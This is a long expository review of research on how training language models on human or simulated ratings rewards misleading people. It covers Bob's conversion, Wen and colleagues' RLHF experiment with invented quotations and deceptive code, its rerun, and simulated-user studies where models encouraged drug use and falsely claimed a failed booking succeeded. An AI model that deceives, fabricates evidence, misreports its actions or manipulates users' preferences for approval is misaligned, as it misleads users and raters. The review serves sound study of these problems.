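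Suppose both machines on offer now are CPU machines. If the assistant shows this truthfully, the person picks their favourite brand, which is worth 1 point but doesn't reveal whether they prefer a GPU machine. The later choice is worth 10 points if the assistant gets it right, so if both preferences are equally likely, a guess is worth 5 on average. The assistant can instead make one of the machines look like a GPU machine and see which one the person picks. The person may lose the 1 point now, but the assistant learns their preference and can get all 10 points later.

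Here the person's choice measures their preferences, and the assistant makes that measurement more useful by giving them false beliefs about the world. With raters, the usual worry is that false beliefs spoil the measurement.

Looking at the whole policy doesn't remove this kind of interference if the person picks whatever looks best to them. The person could instead use a code, such as choosing the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs", and then the assistant wouldn't need to mislead them. But Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since it would require an agreement to ignore the machines' merits. It would be easier for the assistant to ask. They accept that this makes sense for a single decision but think that asking every time would become a burden when there are many. They also prove that the assistant has no need to interfere if it and the person can communicate freely in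 both directions.

### Withholding details to make a choice easier

The third incentive arises even when both sides know the same things. People sometimes choose wrongly even when they have the facts, and they may choose better with fewer facts. Emmons and colleagues model this fallibility with Boltzmann rationality. For two options, this is the sigmoid formula given earlier for raters, applied to β times the difference in expected value, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This β is unrelated to the β in the training objective.

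Someone has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that identifies the better setting but not how much better it is. A person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. With β = 1, the person chooses as follows.

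| What the person reads | Expected advantage of the better setting | Chance of choosing the worse one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| Manual, when the advantage is small | 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| Manual, when the advantage is large | 7 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

A person who always chose correctly would average 4 with either document. The fallible person averages 4σ(4), or about 3.93, with the summary and ½ × 7σ(7) + ½ × σ(1), or about 3.86, with the manual. In half the cases, the manual tells them that little is at stake, which makes them much less reliable, and this loss outweighs the gain from being more reliable in the other half. The best assistant therefore shows them the summary, which counts as interference at both levels because the summary contains strictly less information than the manual.

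The advantage depends on β. When β is below about 0.77, the manual does better, because an unreliable chooser gains a lot from learning that a choice is worth 7 points. As β becomes very large, both documents approach the full 4 points. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information never lowers the expected result for a sufficiently unreliable chooser. For a sufficiently reliable one, it does lower the expected result if it changes only how much better the best option is, not which option is best.

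These results depend on a specific theory of how people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misinterpret. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't include complexity. The person in the model understands the manual perfectly and makes mistakes more often only because the difference is small. The paper includes no experiments with human subjects to test whether people behave this way.

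It does include a simulation in which a person chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random attributes. The person sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute for some products and can hide any product. When the assistant saw none of the attributes, every product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what the person knows about it. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for them. The score counts this as help because it gives no value to making one's own choice.

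### What hidden information can prove

An honest assistant may also have reason to withhold information because of other people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies contests between an attacker and a defender who both hear what an AI system reveals. In some of these contests, revealing information selectively helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, while revealing everything does not.

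An assistant's reducing the information a person sees doesn't prove that it is working against them. Someone who finds that an assistant has shortened a list of software can't tell from the list alone whether it removed programs that wouldn't work or programs made by its developer's competitors. To find out, they would need to know what information the assistant had and how it edits lists in many different cases. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes with what they see and letting them override it.

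These results apply to an assistant that maximises what the person really gets. They don't excuse an assistant trained to maximise the rater's verdict, which may hide things for very different reasons, including the deceptive inflation described earlier.

### When the person's standards can change

The assistance game assumes that the person's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual model for reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions move it between states and earn rewards. The extended model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its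 own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10, while influenced Bob rates them at 100 and −100.

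Each standard also applies when Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants it to keep showing them, even if he stops believing them. The table shows the totals over ten steps when Bob starts in the natural state.

| Whose standard scores each step | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
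| Natural Bob's | −1,000 | 100 |
| Influenced Bob's | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the time of each step | 800 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. If one policy were best by all those standards, it would be a natural choice. Bob's case has no such policy, so a developer has to decide which state's standard to use, and that decision also determines which kinds of influence count as good.

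### Why ratings given at the time reward conversion

The last row of the table adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over n steps, always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100n − 200 in total. Leaving Bob alone earns 10n. Converting him earns less over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30), and the difference keeps growing. Training that maximises the total of these ratings over three or more steps will therefore produce an assistant that converts Bob.

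Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has one of two possible standards and can change permanently from one to the other. If the long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. Any loss from changing the person occurs once, while the gain continues. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have an objective like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A chatbot trained to maximise the total of a user's ratings over a conversation would have a similar objective.

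A larger fixed penalty would only delay the point at which converting Bob increases total reward. If natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should rate the first step at −10,000, but he would have to increase that penalty as the number of steps grew. Influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

In another of their examples, the person's standards before and after being influenced agree on the best policy. The person originally rates inaction at 5 and a certain kind of influence at 0. After the influence, they rate inaction at 25 and further influence at 20, so both standards favour inaction by 5 points. But over ten steps, never influencing the person earns only 50 points, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. The system scores higher by making the person rate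 more generously, even though the person prefers inaction both before and after the change.

Adding up ratings given at different times assumes that a point always means the same thing, and in this example that assumption causes all the harm. If the influence really made the person happier, the higher ratings might count in its favour, but Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgement on which both standards agree.

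### Why freezing the original standards doesn't solve it

One remedy is to learn what the person wants at the start and score everything by that standard. This protects natural Bob, since he never wants to see conspiracy theories. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing him such content. If he then changes his mind for some other reason, the highest-scoring policy is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

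Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for the same encouragement.

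Judging a system by a person's original standards doesn't even ensure that it leaves those standards unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By his original standard, the best assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though this changes what he wants. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step.

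### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose standards count. They find a fault in each.

| Notion | What the system maximises | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person rates it at the time | It often pays to change the person into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step as the person rates it at the end | The original standards count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over a single step |
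| Initial reward | Every step as the person would have rated it at the start | It locks in the original standards, and may still make the person miserable, like Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the standards the person would have had by then without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their standards beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, provided that standards develop as they would have without the system | It is often so cautious that the system can do nothing |
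| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the person's current standards | It limits what the system can do, and some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the standard, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single score: the policy must be at least as good as inaction by every standard, with no further improvement that all would accept | Often only inaction qualifies |

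RLHF for chatbots doesn't correspond neatly to any of these. If each word counts as a step, Carroll and colleagues think it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the answer in the state of mind that reading it produced. If each whole answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. They admit that the first interpretation stretches the idea of a preference change. But it reflects an important feature of ratings, that an answer affects the rater before they judge it.

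Myopic reward seems to avoid the problem with Bob, since converting him takes more than two steps to increase reward. But it still favours clickbait, because the user clicks immediately and loses trust in the recommendations later. A longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, but it would also give the system time to influence users in slower ways, such as encouraging addiction. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. A recommender may seem short-sighted because it picks only the next video, even if it bases that choice on the predicted effect on total viewing time. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining those predictions on fresh data eventually gives the recommender the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

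ParetoUD, their own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. The name stands for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It allows influence when everyone the person might become would prefer it to the system doing nothing. For instance, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, though, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as evidence that caution makes alignment trivial unless it comes with an account of how to evaluate preference changes.

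Inaction isn't always clearly defined, either. A recommender has to recommend something, and a chatbot that gives no answer may also affect the person who asked. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers for welcome influence

Carroll and colleagues test the rule that natural standards should win, which Bob's case may seem to support, by keeping all the numbers and changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Energetic Diana gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

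Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A rule based only on the actions, the possible standards and the numbers can't do both, because all three are the same in the two cases. A rule that favours the original standard protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, and one that favours the later standard does the reverse.

This doesn't prove that nudging Diana is right. She may not want the trainer to bother her, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that overriding her wishes could be paternalistic. But anyone who judges the two cases differently must be relying on something outside the model.

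The model may leave out too much, and a fuller description might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Beliefs are an obvious thing to add. If Bob's standards changed because he came to believe false things, a developer could score the system by what he would want if his beliefs were correct. Diana needn't believe anything false after she exercises. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to treat a mere change of belief as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate beliefs from preferences, moods and biases using the feedback people actually give.

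The same difficulty affects the proposal to find the person's "true" preferences behind the changing ones. A developer would need either a correct model of every way feedback goes wrong or a person in an ideal state of mind, and neither seems attainable. Making θ part of the description of the world and using one large reward function for everything doesn't help either. The developer would still have to choose a reward for showing natural Bob a conspiracy theory, and that choice would decide whose standard counts.

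Philosophers have faced a similar problem with nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards one of them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they judge it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how people judge, and proposed requiring that they approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues describe the requirement in ParetoUD as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test because influenced Bob approves of it, but fails Pettigrew's because natural Bob disapproves. Diana's nudge also fails Pettigrew's test, because tired Diana objects to it.

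People may also care how their standards change. Bob might accept losing his present opinions if he lost them by learning something true, and Diana might be glad to become someone who enjoys exercise. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score actions and their effects on the world but can't directly score the change from one standard to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for these changes to help represent personal autonomy and the legitimacy of influence.

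## Experiments with human raters: does training make wrong answers more convincing?

In the mathematical models, training on ratings can reward work that misleads the rater. Only experiments can show whether this happens with real people, and how strongly. Wen and colleagues presented the best-known experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained language models using stand-ins for human judgement and found that raters then approved far more of the models' wrong answers. Another team later reran part of the experiment after fixing what it considered bugs, and the trained model became more accurate instead.

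### Two tasks with an answer key

The reading task uses QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model picks one of the two and writes an argument for it. The programming task uses APPS, a collection of coding problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests that come with its problem, 34 on average.

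Both policies began as models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. After training them to imitate examples, Wen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated verdicts that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from people's choices on Chatbot Arena.
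- For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

In a pilot study, human raters checked programs in a way similar to the programming reward, writing 2.4 simple tests each on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts. This was nearly as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

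The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had initially hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were paid more for correct verdicts. On the reading task, for example, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

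Raters used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to give their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after reinforcement learning. No rater saw the same question twice.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
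|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. With the task-specific reward, the rate rose by more than half of its starting value.

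Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the trained model might have seemed more misleading because it failed on questions that were harder to check. This also explains why the two reading columns start at different rates even though both runs began with the same model. Their sampling method left roughly 100 such questions per column, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. So the increases are probably not due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

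Which kind of mistake became more common can be worked out from the other figures. The approval rate minus the share of correct answers equals wrong approvals minus wrong rejections, and the error rate equals the sum of the two. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and the share of correct answers fell by 1.8, so the difference rose by 11.2 points, while the sum rose by 7.4. Wrong approvals therefore rose by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fell by 1.9, which is deceptive inflation relative to the starting model.

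Assuming correctness stayed the same, the task-specific reward, by contrast, raised wrong approvals by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so the raters also became worse at recognising correct answers. Their final error rate of 58.5% was worse than a coin toss, partly because "unsure" counted as a rejection, which made it an error when the answer was correct.

Error rates rose for 71% of the raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The raters also kept trying. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After the training, they also approved more of the wrong answers on the reading task with 100%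 confidence.

### How the wrong answers won approval

The model made up evidence even before reinforcement learning, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the question was whether redirecting money to open-access journals would improve publications or bring publishers more funds. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about costs. After training, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of researchers' names and sums in the billions, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

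Raters were sometimes misled even when they had the passage. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a story, are robots or aliens. The trained model wrongly argued that they are aliens, citing selected lines from the story. Training also removed some obvious signs of error. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent.

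In programming, the trained model's wrong programs passed the tests that raters thought of. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote, while the starting model's program failed the rater's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with nested loops instead of separate helper functions, so the rater had to rely on testing. Programs from the trained model were less likely to contain the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

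In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests. This favours programs that work on easy inputs, and raters also tend to write tests with easy inputs. Training would presumably have produced the same programs if no person had looked at them.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues' classifier did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

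### Training on correctness itself

Wen and colleagues also tested whether any reinforcement learning makes a model more convincing, whatever the reward. They trained the models on the true reward and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the other rewards. In programming, the raters' confidence also matched the facts better.

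This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, but the comparison for the reading task is slightly confounded. The true reward depended only on which option the model chose, so training on it did nothing to improve the arguments. Raters found them unconvincing and often said they were unsure. The task-specific reward was lower for a weak argument, so the two runs differ both in whether the reward was accurate and in whether it depended on the arguments. A fairer comparison would reward good arguments only when the answer is correct.

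### The rerun with full stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* for the ICLR 2026 blog track, had planned to build on the experiment. They ran its code for the reading task with the general reward and reproduced the basic pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

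The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2, the model in the original experiment, can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with the full and the shortened story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for about 86–88% of questions. Its judgments are imperfect, but when given the full story, it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly.

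Given these numbers, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would score only about 56–57%, unless the wording of the options hinted at the right answers. The original model started at about 52%, so it could gain only around five points of accuracy by reading perfectly, but there was no such limit on how convincing its arguments could become.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the story, so they could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones.

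In their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because they needed a model that could read more text. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and used a reward-model prompt closer to the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which labelled quotations that matched the text. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

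The write-up also says that accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training. The starting score is worse than guessing between two options, probably because many early responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

### What the rerun leaves open

The corrected run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues did another run that kept the newer model and the new prompts but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which supports their view that the missing text had prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly.

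But the run also weakens their claim that the missing information was "entirely" responsible for the reward hacking, by which they mean that the training reward rose while accuracy fell. The information was missing in this run too, but accuracy didn't fall. The new model or the new prompts, which they didn't test separately, must have made some difference. They do say that the original result is fragile either way.

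It is also unclear whether the problem went away in that run. If the training reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the policy is earning a higher score from the reward model without getting better at the task. Wen and colleagues were looking for approval that rises out of proportion to correctness, which can happen even if correctness doesn't fall. Only human raters could have shown whether the wrong answers had become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

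They also didn't rerun training with the task-specific reward. They see no reason why it would be free of the same problems, since that reward model was trained on data without the stories. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics chips, and their computing budget was small.

For programming, they only inspected the data and checked the starting model. The code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy might respond by writing denser code that is harder for raters to read. But in the forum version of the critique (2025), they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. So the programming increase, from 29.6% to 47.9%, remains largely unchallenged, though the reward behind it came from two tests rather than people's ratings.

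### The original team's reply

The forum version, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem under controlled conditions, and said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They hadn't prompted the models to deceive or trained them on examples of deception, and they argued that a reward isn't an intentional incentive to deceive just because a model can exploit it. They still considered the resulting behaviour unintended, because the flaws in the reward models were quite different from the ways people were eventually misled.

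They also defended the setup as realistic, arguing that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article stands in for a hurried rater. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford the computing power the largest laboratories use for long texts.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents its training as standard practice and never mentions these restrictions. They are right that it never mentions shortening the stories. An appendix does omit the story from its list of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw the beginning of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out from the list what each model saw.

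They also point out that the raters in Khan and colleagues' earlier research, which the original team cites as a precedent, could not see the story either but had software that showed which quotations were real.

### Is a judge without the story realistic?

A reward model that scores arguments about a story it can't see is a clear case of the partial observability in Lang and colleagues' theory. If developers often train against such judges, the original experiment supports the theory and adds to it. The policy learned to argue by training against an automatic judge that couldn't see the story, and its arguments then misled people who could see the story and were paid to answer correctly.

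But the theory also assumes that the policy sees everything, and in this experiment the policy saw almost as little as the judge. Neither had the story, so the judge couldn't penalise invented evidence, and the policy couldn't find the right answer and could raise its score only by arguing better. The original experiment therefore doesn't show that training favours persuasion over correctness when the policy is capable of both.

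The table gives accuracy on the reading task with the general reward, according to what each model could see.

| | Policy sees the start of the story | Policy sees the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model sees no story | About 52% → 50% (original); near chance (newer model) | Neither team tried this |
| Reward model sees the full story | Neither team tried this | 49% → 72% (newer model) |

The top right cell is the most important for the theory and the closest to everyday use, such as when ChatGPT users rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. A policy in this cell could use the story to answer correctly or to find quotations that support a wrong answer, and a judge who can't see the story might reward both equally.

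The original team's defence is therefore stronger for the judge than for the policy. Raters often lack the time or the documents to check an answer, but no developer would want to train a model to answer questions about text it hasn't received. If many developers do so by accident, that is a reason to fix their software, but such accidents are weak evidence of what human feedback does when the software works.

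Even if neither restriction is realistic, the experiment shows that training against a poor enough judge can produce arguments that mislead careful people. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF does this, and the 24-point increase isn't a usable estimate. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question how much it happens when developers train on paid annotators' ratings.

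### Persuasive debaters and persuasive advisers

Khan and colleagues had earlier tested people who couldn't see the story but could read arguments from models that had seen it. They used the same collection of reading questions, again with two options each. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the rater wasn't told whether it was right. The table shows how often people and language-model judges chose the correct answer.

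| | People | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human figures come from 21 raters, chosen from 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. With a single adviser, 78% accuracy means people accepted correct answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With a debate, the gap was 76 points.

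Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments for each turn and using another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. This required no answer key, so nothing in the process favoured the truth. More persuasive debaters nevertheless made judges more accurate, because the optimisation helped the side with the correct answer more. More persuasive single advisers made judges less accurate, because the optimisation helped advisers more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so they had more to gain when defending wrong ones.

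So training a model to persuade doesn't always mislead its judge. Whether it does depends on whether anything in the process can expose a bad argument. An opposing debater has a reason to quote the line that an adviser would leave out. When people judged single advisers wrongly, it was most often because they failed to get the key quotations out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the single-adviser setup, because the model presents one answer and has no opponent to point out its flaws. A rater who compares two answers may notice that they disagree, but neither answer was written to rebut the other.

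The trends with increasing persuasiveness come only from language-model judges. People judged just the most persuasive version of each model, so the experiment doesn't show that further optimisation would help or harm them as it did the language-model judges. Khan and colleagues also selected the best arguments from a fixed model rather than training it to produce them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later trained on debates, with a weaker model as the judge, and found that the judge was harder to exploit than when the policy had no opponent.

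The raters in these debates also knew which quotations were real. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support it, and the rater could not tell. They used models that had already been through RLHF and tended to be honest, so a deliberately deceptive model might do better with false arguments.

### Later studies with people

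Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the dispute, but none repeats the original comparison with human raters and full stories. Two compare debate with a single adviser on factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after talking to a single adviser.

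Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life, and included a single adviser to represent the signal that RLHF gets from raters. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. Five experiments shared 507 participants, so the final 9-point gap between the two groups isn't decisive. Still, in both studies, a single adviser who may be arguing for either side failed to help people. The adviser did help in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the adviser had a story that the rater lacked and software checked the quotations.

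Other researchers have optimised models directly for their influence on people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion on a political issue. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, this selection moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. For the leading commercial models of the time, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, which limited the benefit of selecting among them.

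Across three experiments with almost 77,000 participants, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. These inaccurate claims resemble the invented statistics in the reading task, but these models were explicitly told to persuade, and were rewarded for changing people's opinions rather than for gaining their approval.

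In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model first on persuasive arguments and then on pairs in which one argument had changed people's minds more than the other. Training on the arguments made the model's texts more persuasive, but training on the pairs added almost nothing (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). The 835 participants read single texts rather than conversing with the model, and a text from GPT-4 persuaded them no more than a neutral one did, so the experiment may have been too insensitive to detect a small effect. Still, it suggests that training on human preferences won't reliably make a model more persuasive, even when the preferences are about persuasion.

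People might learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a model's influence over people taking a quiz faded over repeated interactions, but it still persuaded them better than paid humans did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how far such learning depends on seeing the correct answers. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant, which researchers instructed to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-correct assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant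 persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-correct one 38%.

The assistants in this study followed instructions and weren't trained against these participants, so the result doesn't show that RLHF makes models misleading. But it suggests that raters won't correct the problem just by gaining experience. A rater who approves a wrong answer usually doesn't find out, because developers ask for ratings mainly where they have no answer key.

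## Experiments with simulated raters and users

Some of the behaviour the theory predicts is too harmful to test on people. To learn whether training on users' ratings makes a chatbot encourage drug use, researchers would have to let it talk to people who are tempted by drugs, retrain it on their ratings and let it talk to them again. Researchers usually have a second language model play the user instead. This model reads a conversation and a description of a person, then gives the rating that person might give.

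Experiments with simulated raters can show that a certain way of rating rewards harmful behaviour, and can test whether a model learns that behaviour in training. Researchers build in much of the reward when they write the user's description, but they don't control what the model learns. Training can only strengthen answers that the model tries, and a well-behaved model may never try the harmful ones. A simulation can't show how many real people would give such ratings.

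*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using their demographic details and their own account of what they value and want from AI. Over the whole group, the simulated rankings put the models in nearly the same order as the human ones, although this isn't a demanding test with only four models. The simulation was poor at predicting individuals' preferences. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, against 25% for a random guess. When it read the person's real conversations, it did so 40.1% of the time. When people expressed their preferences in two different ways, they gave the same favourite in 68.8% of cases.

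The simulated users shared one relevant human bias, favouring sycophantic conversations about as strongly as real people did. But when they held their own conversations, they gave less weight than people did to a model's attempts to befriend them, so simulations may underestimate how well such attempts work.

Two of the four models had learned from ratings that real people gave in an earlier study. On a ten-point scale, they scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for trying to form a relationship with the user. These increases are modest, and a language model assigned the scores. But because the training ratings came from people, the direction of the effect is not just a product of simulation.

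### Four ways to earn a thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study far more harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and put it in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do |
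|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they already want to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, and even advise on how to do it |
| Booking assistance | Good news about a booking, although the booking tool returns an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | The conversation in general, if they have just tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
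| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The settings had 28 variations and about 128,000 opening situations, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except in the advice setting, where it wasn't realistic enough, so GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings.

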